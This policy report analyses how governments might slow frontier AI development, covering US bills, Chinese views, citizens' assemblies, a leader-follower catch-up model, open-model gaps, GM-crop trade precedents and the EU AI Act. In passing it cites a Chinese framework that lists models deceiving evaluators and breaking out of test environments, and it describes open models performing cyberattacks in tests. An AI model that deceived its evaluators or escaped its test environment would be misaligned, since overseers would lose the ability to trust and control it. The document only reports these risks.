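This argument is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone. It is much weaker against audits or incident reports, which American companies could accept without losing their lead. It is also the argument most likely to persuade the large group of Americans who want AI to slow down and want their country to stay ahead. A government that agrees with them on both points can say it would slow down if China did, without ever having to test that claim.

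### Movement since the November elections

Since the elections, lawmakers have produced bills that would give the government real power over the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a fourth, from July, which its sponsor now wants passed before the new Congress meets.

| Bill | Who examines the models | What the government could do |
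|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require a licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No examiner; companies report incidents within 15 days | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

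Only the SAFE draft deals with pacing directly. It would let CAISI, a federal testing centre, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft has one Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the extra year at the low end of what Amodei hopes to gain.

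The Kill Switch bill has a different weakness, which is that it might not have applied to the accident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing.

Forecasts of what will pass differ widely. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first months of 2027 that sets tough standards and requires approval of the most powerful models, and thinks that Trump, looking for someone to blame for his defeat, might even sign it. According to International Business Times, *Time* expects no sweeping federal law soon. Democrats have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee because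 they want to protect their own jurisdiction. The bills show that restricting American developers is now a respectable position in Congress, but they do not yet show that it has 60 votes in the Senate, let alone 67.

Congress has also hardened towards China. After a scandal over whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through a Singaporean customer, leaders of both parties in the House backed new limits on chip exports. Congress could therefore be more willing to slow American companies but less willing to offer China anything in return, which would expand Putnam's win-set in one direction and shrink it in another.

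### What China's leaders fear

China's leaders worry about AI too, but mostly about different things. *China is scared of AI*, a *New York Times* opinion article (Chan, 2026), lists deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, users who become psychologically dependent on chatbots, and unrest that could grow into a movement against the Communist Party. Chinese regulation reflects these fears. Developers must register most new public models with the government and pass a series of tests before release, and other rules limit how human a chatbot may seem.

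Chinese officials have recently added cyberattacks to their concerns about AI. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. Chen Yixin, the head of China's main security agency, then warned that adversaries could use American models against critical infrastructure. An American security company further alarmed officials by using AI to build an experimental tool that could break into accounts on WeChat, a messaging service with 1.4 billion users.

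Chan sees only limited signs of concern about AI escaping human control. Chinese companies also use AI to improve AI, but they have less computing power and think people are still far from losing control of AI progress. Policymakers seem to agree. If they think catastrophe is unlikely, they have little reason to accept a delay to prevent it while their companies are trying to catch up with American ones.

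Technical bodies in China nonetheless describe the danger in terms that an American safety researcher would recognise. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, says AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments. In the framework, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, asks developers to check safety during training as well as afterwards.

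But the framework is guidance, and it does not give outside evaluators the right to enter a laboratory. China's binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public on the mainland. Regulators can then inspect the service's training data and algorithms. A model that a company uses only internally seems to fall largely outside these rules, and Zhao says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. Self-improvement would happen during internal use, and many Chinese models reach the rest of the world through open weights. China has identified the risks that worry Amodei, but its enforceable rules mainly cover services offered to the public.

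### How Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown

China's foreign ministry responded two days after Amodei published his first essay, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the industry because it combined a request for cooperation with continued limits on China's access to chips.

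Sacks treats this as a rejection of pacing. Zhao reads it more narrowly, as a reply to Amodei's framing and not a position on any particular mechanism. The wording supports Zhao's reading, since the ministry objected to threats and rivalry but did not discuss waiting periods, evaluators or limits on training. A social media account linked to Chinese state media even set a condition for substantive talks, that the United States first show that its safety rules bind its own companies. A voluntary accord does not obviously meet that condition.

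*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that Beijing would cooperate, citing encouraging statements from Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI is an American research group that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws and emergency systems to keep AI under human command. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against reckless competition between countries. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

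MIRI chose the statements because they were encouraging, so they cannot show how common such views are. The warnings of human extinction come from scientists such as Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The officials talk instead about control, shared rules and the United Nations. Nobody MIRI quotes proposes that China develop its models more slowly.

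Chan's account and MIRI's are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Chinese leaders can sincerely want an agreement against runaway AI while believing that the danger is too distant to justify a delay. Chan thinks the two governments could work together against terrorists who use AI and systems that attack networks by accident. Zhao expects the new US-China talks to start with such matters. Agreements on them are probably already within both governments' win-sets.

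The prospects of Amodei's larger package are harder to judge. Its export controls may reassure American senators that a slowdown won't hand China the lead, so dropping them may lose votes in Washington. But they are also what Beijing finds most objectionable, and keeping them makes a Chinese refusal more likely. The optimistic possibility is a repeat of Bonn, in which Chinese officials who already fear losing control of AI use an American offer to win an argument at home. Some Chinese scientists evidently share that fear, but it is much less clear whether they have allies strong enough to overrule the people who want China to catch up.

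### Governments that want access or a say

Many other governments want more AI, and China and the United States are both recruiting them. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The American initiative, Pax Silica, brings together countries such as Japan, Britain and Australia to cooperate on AI supply chains.

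India's government listed "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles in the AI guidelines it published in November 2025. In February 2026 it hosted an international summit in New Delhi, where wider access to computing power was one of the themes. A government with these priorities may well support international safety rules, as the Indian public does, but it will ask what it gets in return for waiting.

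The United Arab Emirates hopes to sell computing power as it has sold oil. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips. A limit on AI training could leave some of that investment idle, but the Emirates depend too heavily on the United States to ignore such a limit.

France has its own AI developer, Mistral, and wants Europe to rely less on American companies. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of AI investment around the Paris summit of February 2025. During the negotiations over the EU's AI law, France had joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models. A French government that feared falling behind might see an American pause as a chance to catch up.

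None of these policies proves that a government would refuse a slowdown agreed by the United States and China, but they do suggest that some governments would lose more from it than others.

### A global citizens' assembly

If governments represent their publics this imperfectly, one answer is to ask the publics directly. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for this since at least 2023, when *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed that randomly chosen citizens deliberate on AI. In September 2026, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, applied the idea to the pace of AI.

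In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt rather than the usual prisoner's dilemma. Hunters who stay together catch a stag that feeds everyone, but one who doubts the others will leave to catch a hare, and the stag escapes. Everybody prefers the stag, so the hunters need assurance more than punishment. The embedded evaluators could supply some of that assurance, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who judge by the companies' own thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness all sides find credible, and propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments.

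The stag hunt comparison holds only if each side would rather slow down together than race. Country B in the previous section preferred this only when much of its gain came from not falling behind. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers think the danger is remote, they may not see a shared slowdown as better than racing, and assurance alone would not change their minds.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes how to reach such an assembly in three stages:

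1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should and should never do, and produce a draft charter within months.
2. Participants from around the world discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Citizens' assemblies meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible, and send their results to a final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations.

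The main objection to the charter is that no government would have to obey it. Landemore accepts this and compares the charter to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or to chips. But only those who control the chips could withhold them, and they are mainly the United States, its allies and their companies. The threat would do little to restrain the United States, which would have to agree to any slowdown.

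She also concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. The gap is worst in China, where it also matters most because the Chinese government has to be persuaded. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access there, so a consultation through their products would miss most of the Chinese public.

A citizen assembly might not ask for a slower pace. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety would not come up as a concern in most assemblies outside a few countries. It compares a global assembly on AI now to one on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have called air pollution important and left climate change for later. Governments could then have cited that result for years. Landemore would publish results by region so that disagreements stay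 visible, and she expects Africans and Indians to put more weight on development than Westerners do. Regional results would accurately record what people want, but somebody else would still have to choose the pace.

A narrower task might suit an assembly better. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening one before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, because there will be little time to deliberate once the emergency starts. For example, citizens could decide what kind of test result should stop a training run, and leave evaluators to determine whether a model has produced one.

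## What happens when one country slows down alone

A government can slow its own AI developers without a treaty or foreign inspectors, and unlike a citizens' assembly, it can give binding orders. The difficulty is leakage, where an activity that one country restricts continues or grows in another. If the United States stops training more capable models and Chinese companies continue, people everywhere may still get those models, but later and from developers under different rules. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends largely on the length of that delay.

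### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November, calculates this delay for two imaginary countries, a leader and a follower. The follower makes progress in two ways:

monthly progress = a + δ × (F − B)

F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's, so F − B is the gap between them. The follower's own research adds a to B each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's technical knowledge to the follower, closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the follower gets ahead, it has nothing left to copy, so the diffusion term becomes zero.

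Suppose the leader stops when the follower is 100 points behind. Until then, both countries were advancing by 16.7 points a month, which made the lead six months. The follower was getting 3.4 of those points from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap in points | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
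| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

After the leader stops, the follower closes 41 points of the gap in the first three months but only 12 in the last three, because it has less and less to copy. It catches up in (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months, or 12 here, where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the points the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ is the monthly rate at which copying closes the remaining gap. A follower that started at the same speed but relied entirely on its own research would need only six months.

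In Gan's full version, a rises over time as the follower adds computing power and its models become more useful to its researchers. With the numbers Gan chose, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

In Gan's model, a country with a six-month lead can stop completely for a year. Amodei sets a stricter limit. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

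The leader can also slow down without stopping. In the example above, it stays ahead indefinitely if it advances by at least 3.4 points a month, the speed of the follower's own research. If it halves its speed, its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 37 and stays there. In the full model, the leader could stay ahead by using less than 1 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But its lead could then shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to respond if the follower did something alarming.

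### Why a cautious rule can raise the danger

Gan also models the chance of catastrophe between the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a leader moving at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second, with a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later AI system by almost two thirds, but the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

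The table shows the percentage chance of a catastrophe anywhere when the leader adopts various policies and the follower keeps racing. In the second and third columns, the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. In the last column, the slower country continues to the end and can still cause a catastrophe.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Chance if both countries finish |
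|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80 | 13 | 99 |
| Pause 12 months and do more safety research | 29 | 10 | 94 |
| Pause 12 months and use the computing power to serve customers | 71 | 18 | 96 |
| Keep racing, but move computing power from customers to safety research | 57 | 16 | 99 |
| Limit the risk in any month | 97 | 47 | 99 |
| Use only older models for research | 87 | 36 | 97 |

The last two policies make the leader's own development safer. If the follower did not exist, the monthly limit would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the ban on using the newest models for research would cut it to 68. But with the follower racing, the limit raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and the ban raises it to 87.

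An early pause and a monthly limit have different effects because they slow the leader at different times. Three quarters of the leader's danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed run, when its models are most capable. A pause at the start adds months while models are relatively weak, and the leader then passes through the dangerous stage quickly and with more safety knowledge. The monthly limit slows the leader most when the danger is greatest. The follower catches up then, and two countries run very dangerous models at once, one of them with much less safety knowledge.

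Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors, which is similar to the ban on using the newest models for research. Gan's result suggests that regulators should check how a rule would affect the follower before adopting it in one country, though it does not show that such a short wait would raise global risk.

Both pauses in the table last 12 months, but the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent if the leader uses the time for safety research and 71 percent if it uses the computing power to serve customers. The safety work reduces the risk much more than the delay itself does.

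Even the better pause helps much less if the follower continues after the leader finishes, lowering the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the pause lowers that chance to 47 percent. A country that slows down alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research, even with its rival.

### How much rests on the assumptions

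Gan describes the numbers as an illustration. The lengths of the lead and the catch-up, the 18-month run and the 75 percent risk all come from one scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgment. The 12-month catch-up is therefore an assumption, and Gan set the strength of diffusion to fit it. In a simpler version of the calculation, keeping the 12 months but lengthening the lead from six months to eight would imply that diffusion supplies 58 percent of the follower's progress. A lead of four months would imply 94 percent.

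Gan wrote the paper alone, using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft. Reasonable changes to the inputs alter the paper's conclusions. If the run takes 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 29 percent. In the model, the follower also races at full speed whatever the leader does, so the results cannot show whether a pause would persuade or provoke it.

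Estimates of computing power provide a partial check on the role of diffusion. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The figures in the first section imply a ratio of 5 to 1. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so if nothing else differed, China's own research would run at 25 percent of American speed under the first ratio and 45 percent under the second.

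Gan's main case assumes that the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which requires more diffusion. In variants of the model, the follower catches up in 9.1 months if its research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed, and in 7.6 months at 42 percent. If computing power is a fair guide, a unilateral pause could safely last longer than the lead, but probably not twice as long.

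### How far behind the followers are

The assumed six-month lead has better support, because several organisations have measured it. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

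Government tests tend to show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the American federal testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results put it only about two months behind. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI's figure is more credible because the centre included non-public tests and chose its tests before seeing the results.

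*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, close to CAISI's figure. The post acknowledges that outside providers sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. This is less of a problem for CAISI's figure because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself and reproduced one of the company's published results.

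In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, estimates that leading open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months for the best open-weight model on a similar measure.

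A single impressive release can make the gap look much smaller than it is. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a web page design test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

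The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, suggested that it could reach nine months, because Chinese companies have less access to rented American chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy. As a trade-press estimate, this deserves less weight than the tests.

None of these figures measures how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped, because American models kept improving throughout. They also compare only models that companies have released or let others test. If American companies are holding back more capable models than Chinese companies are, the American lead in development is larger than the lead in products.

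Better measurements may not settle how much of its lead a country can safely give up by pausing. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view, no lead over China would be large enough for the United States to slow down.

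### Open models and countries that never approved them

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, people around the world can download them immediately. Companies and governments can run the model on their own systems, and so can people in countries whose regulators have never examined it. A government can forbid its use, but the developer cannot switch off copies on private machines. AISI points out that after release a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its safeguards.

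An American pause would not keep dangerous abilities out of America. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish in late July, completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be a harder target.

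Price makes this kind of leakage more likely. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Customers outside the United States already have a reason to choose the cheaper models, and they would have another if American models stopped improving.

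Rules that apply only to closed models can push users in the same direction. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but apparently not open ones so far. A country could extend its rules to open models that its own companies publish, but it would still have no control over those that foreign developers publish abroad.

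A pause can still give other countries more time to prepare. In Gan's example, the follower reaches the leader's present capability in six months if the leader keeps racing, and in 12 months if the leader stops. Suppose one of the leader's current models is good at breaking into hospitals' computers. If the leader stopped, hospitals would have twice as long to repair their systems before anyone could download an equally capable model.

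### The case for going first

Because so much diffusion comes from the leader, a pause by the leader also slows the follower. In the example, the follower gains 200 points over 12 months if both countries race, but only 100 if the leader stops. Leakage is therefore incomplete, but the leader gives up 200 points of its own progress, twice what the follower loses.

How much a leader's pause slows the follower depends on what the leader does with its existing models. Companies can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, many people credit distillation for much of the recent Chinese progress, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. If an American company stops training but keeps selling its best model, rivals can still train on that model's answers.

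The leader could make copying harder by withholding its newest models or protecting them better. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But withholding models also cuts off customers in countries such as Brazil or Kenya. Limits on chips would instead slow the follower's own research.

The leader's restraint may also persuade the follower to slow down if the follower is racing out of fear, but this can fail completely if the follower is racing to win. Country B in the second section raced mainly for fear of falling behind. Once A stopped, B would gain only 3 from going ahead, which is less than its expected loss of 5. But A's pause also gives B a chance to take the lead. If B values that chance at more than 2, its total gain is more than 5 and it goes ahead anyway.

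China's intentions are not clear enough to say which kind of country it is. The commentary linked to Chinese state media is somewhat encouraging because it called for proof, before substantive talks, that American safety rules bind American companies. A US statute could supply that proof even if it required nothing of China, but a voluntary pause could not, because the company could end it at any time.

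Acting alone may therefore be a useful way to open a negotiation. A government could announce a limited pause, publish the safety research it produces, and state in advance what it would do if the follower narrowed the gap to, say, three months. It would learn something about the follower's intentions without risking its whole lead. The plan works only if the government can measure the gap to within three months, and current estimates for the same model differ by more than that.

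### What the pauses of 2026 show about rivals

If restraint were contagious, OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's training delay might have led rivals to slow down as well.

There is little sign that Chinese developers slowed down. By October Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, and by late November Moonshot had a successor to Kimi K3. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, a less demanding commitment, but responded to the training delay by proposing rules.

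This is weak evidence that rivals would ignore a national slowdown. OpenAI's pause followed an accident, so competitors could have seen it as a repair. Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so rivals may not have known earlier that there was an example to follow, although its share prospectus had mentioned a delay. In both cases other American companies could continue, so a Chinese developer that also paused would still have faced most of the same competition.

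A later slowdown in China would not prove that Anthropic's example had worked, because Chinese companies may slow down for other reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Someone who looked only at the dates might conclude that the company had followed Anthropic's lead.

The pauses are also too recent to show how restraint affects a developer's competitive position. In late November, with its next pretraining run on hold, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That model, trained before the delay, scored 65, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model. Any damage to Anthropic's lead would appear only in 2027, when the postponed model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

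## Rules imposed through access to a market

A government that cannot stop foreign developers from building a model can still decide whether they may sell it in its country. A developer that badly needs that market may change the model for customers everywhere. The cautious country would then affect people abroad without consulting their governments. This kind of influence matters most to the European Union, which has little AI computing power but a market that few companies want to lose.

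### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the EU's power to set rules beyond its borders the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects, and according to the paper, parts of the EU's AI rules were likely to have them too.

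Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, and AI meets some of them better than others:

1. The market must be large. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries. What counts is the revenue a company would lose by leaving, so the same market has more power over some developers than over others.
2. Regulators must be able to enforce their rules. EU officials have broad legal powers over AI but few specialists. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the 140 staff of the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI, work on safety.
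3. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others as well. EU law on AI is binding, while the American accord of September 2026 is voluntary. But EU law requires developers to manage risks and does not tell them how fast they may go.
4. Consumers must be unable to move. An investor can take capital out of a strict country, but a shopper in Lyon buys in Lyon. Online services weaken this condition. Fortune (2025) described guides that taught Europeans to reach blocked tools, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A hospital is less likely to buy software that way.
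5. The product must be costly to make in separate versions. If it isn't, a company can obey the rule in one market and ignore it in the others.

In most cases, the cost of offering separate versions determines whether one market's rule delays releases elsewhere. Suppose Europe requires a safety check that takes three months. A company that sells there can release its model later in Europe than elsewhere, delay it everywhere, or leave Europe, and it will choose whichever costs least.

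| Cost of treating Europe separately | Cost of following the European rule everywhere | Cost of leaving Europe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 20 | Europe waits, others do not |
| 40 | 15 | 20 | Everyone waits |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | The company leaves Europe |

Only the middle row of the table describes a Brussels effect. For AI, the figure in the first column depends on what the rule covers. A company can cheaply release a finished model in one country and not in another by refusing accounts from the second. But it trains the model once for all its customers, and training a separate European model would mean paying twice for the most expensive stage. A rule about release therefore tends to affect only the market that imposes it, while a rule about training could spread to other markets if the company would rather comply than leave.

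### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops have been the longest test of this kind of power. Scientists alter the genes of these crops, usually so that the plants resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. The first shipments of modified soya reached Europe that autumn, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The disease, though unrelated to genetic modification, left many Europeans unwilling to believe officials who said food was safe. Supermarkets dropped modified ingredients. In 2010 the EU's Eurobarometer survey still found about three opponents of modified food for every supporter.

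In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified products until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. Although no law imposed the freeze, applications stalled, and the EU did not approve another modified crop until May 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. Its panel reported in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in 24 of the 27 applications in dispute. It also ruled against six member states that had banned products the EU had already approved, because they had not based the bans on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or question the EU's right to require approval before sale.

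The exporters won the case but gained few European customers. Labels made it easy for shops to avoid modified food. Since 2015, EU countries have also been able to ban planting an approved crop for reasons such as land use, without showing that it is dangerous. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal.

Europe's caution did little to stop these crops elsewhere. According to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes and tracks them, the area planted worldwide grew from about 40 million hectares in 1999 to 68 million in 2003, during the freeze. It reached 190 million hectares in 29 countries in 2019, with 91 percent in the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India. Russia, Peru and Zambia still do not allow commercial planting. The EU itself imports large amounts of modified soya for its livestock, and shops do not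 have to label the meat.

Monsanto, the American company behind many of the early genetically modified crops, shelved a weedkiller-tolerant wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse all their wheat. Grain from many farms mixes in the same silos and ships, and keeping the modified wheat separate would have been expensive. Because the foreign customers mattered, their caution helped to keep the crop out of American fields. Importers outside Europe have this power too. In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat on condition that Brazil, its largest customer, agreed to import it, and farmers could not sell it freely until Brazil had done so.

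Zambia's refusal of food aid in 2002 is harder to interpret. During a drought that left more than two million Zambians short of food, President Levy Mwanawasa rejected American maize that might be genetically modified. Other governments in the region accepted such maize if it was milled into flour, which cannot be planted, but Zambia refused even the flour. Officials cited possible harm to health, the danger to local maize varieties and the loss of exports to Europe. The concern about exports suggests that the decision partly reflected the risk tolerance of Zambia's customers. But milling would have addressed that concern, so officials must also have worried about health or distrusted the donor's assurances.

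The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty in force since 2003, protects a country's right to refuse imports of living genetically modified organisms. An exporter needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment of modified seeds or other modified organisms intended for release into the environment. The importing country bases its decision on a risk assessment, but may refuse even if scientists are uncertain about the harm. The rules for grain meant for food or processing are looser. More than 170 parties have joined, but the United States, Canada and Argentina have not, and the WTO panel declined to apply the protocol against them.

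An AI treaty similar to the one for seeds would let each country decide which models to admit without setting a pace for the countries that build them. It would work less well than the seed treaty, because models can be downloaded without passing through customs.

### How much caution trade law allows

WTO rules on food safety let each member choose how much risk to accept, but require it to base its measures on a risk assessment. The leading case, *EC-Hormones*, concerned an EU ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that the EU could aim for more protection than international standards provide. It also ruled that a risk assessment did not have to quantify the danger, and that a government could rely on respected scientists who held a minority view.

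The EU lost anyway, because its studies dealt with the hormones in general and not with the residues in meat from treated cattle. It kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, and Canada on a smaller amount. A rich market can therefore keep a rule that trade law does not support if it accepts tariffs on its exports.

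The decision distinguishes the two kinds of disagreement described in the first section. Under a similar rule, countries A and B could lawfully regulate differently because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Country C, which considers catastrophe more likely than D does, would need some scientific basis for its estimate.

The ruling on modified crops also limited how long regulators can delay a decision. The EU had argued that it was waiting for better legislation and that the science was still developing, but the panel accepted neither as a reason to leave applications undecided. A pacing rule that required developers to wait until researchers understood their models better would resemble the EU's freeze on approvals. A wait of 60 to 90 days for specified tests would be easier to defend.

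These rulings are only a guide, because the food safety rules do not cover AI. A model that customers use over the internet probably counts as a service. Under the WTO's agreement on services, each country chose which sectors to open, and it may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or public order. Enforcement is also weak because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. For a government that bars American models, US tariffs are a bigger threat than a WTO ruling.

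### What the EU AI Act requires of foreign developers

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), companies outside the EU must comply if the results of their AI systems affect people in the EU. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and the products built on them.

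All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must test these models (including by deliberately trying to misuse them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

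These duties still apply to developers who publish a model under an open licence, including, at least in principle, Chinese companies that offer advanced open-weight models in Europe.

Some of these duties are hard to confine to Europe. A developer cannot protect a model from theft for its European customers alone, and a test for dangerous abilities gives the same result wherever the buyer lives. Europe's rules on security, testing and documentation are probably the most likely to produce a Brussels effect, because a company that has done this work for Europe gains little by withholding it elsewhere.

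There is little evidence of such an effect yet. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers around the world still use GDPR terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. Pew found trust in the EU as a regulator in many countries, but the study reports that few governments have so far imitated the Act. However, privacy policies are not where one would expect to find rules about dangerous models, and the study predates the Act's enforcement.

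### The first uses of the Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers report.

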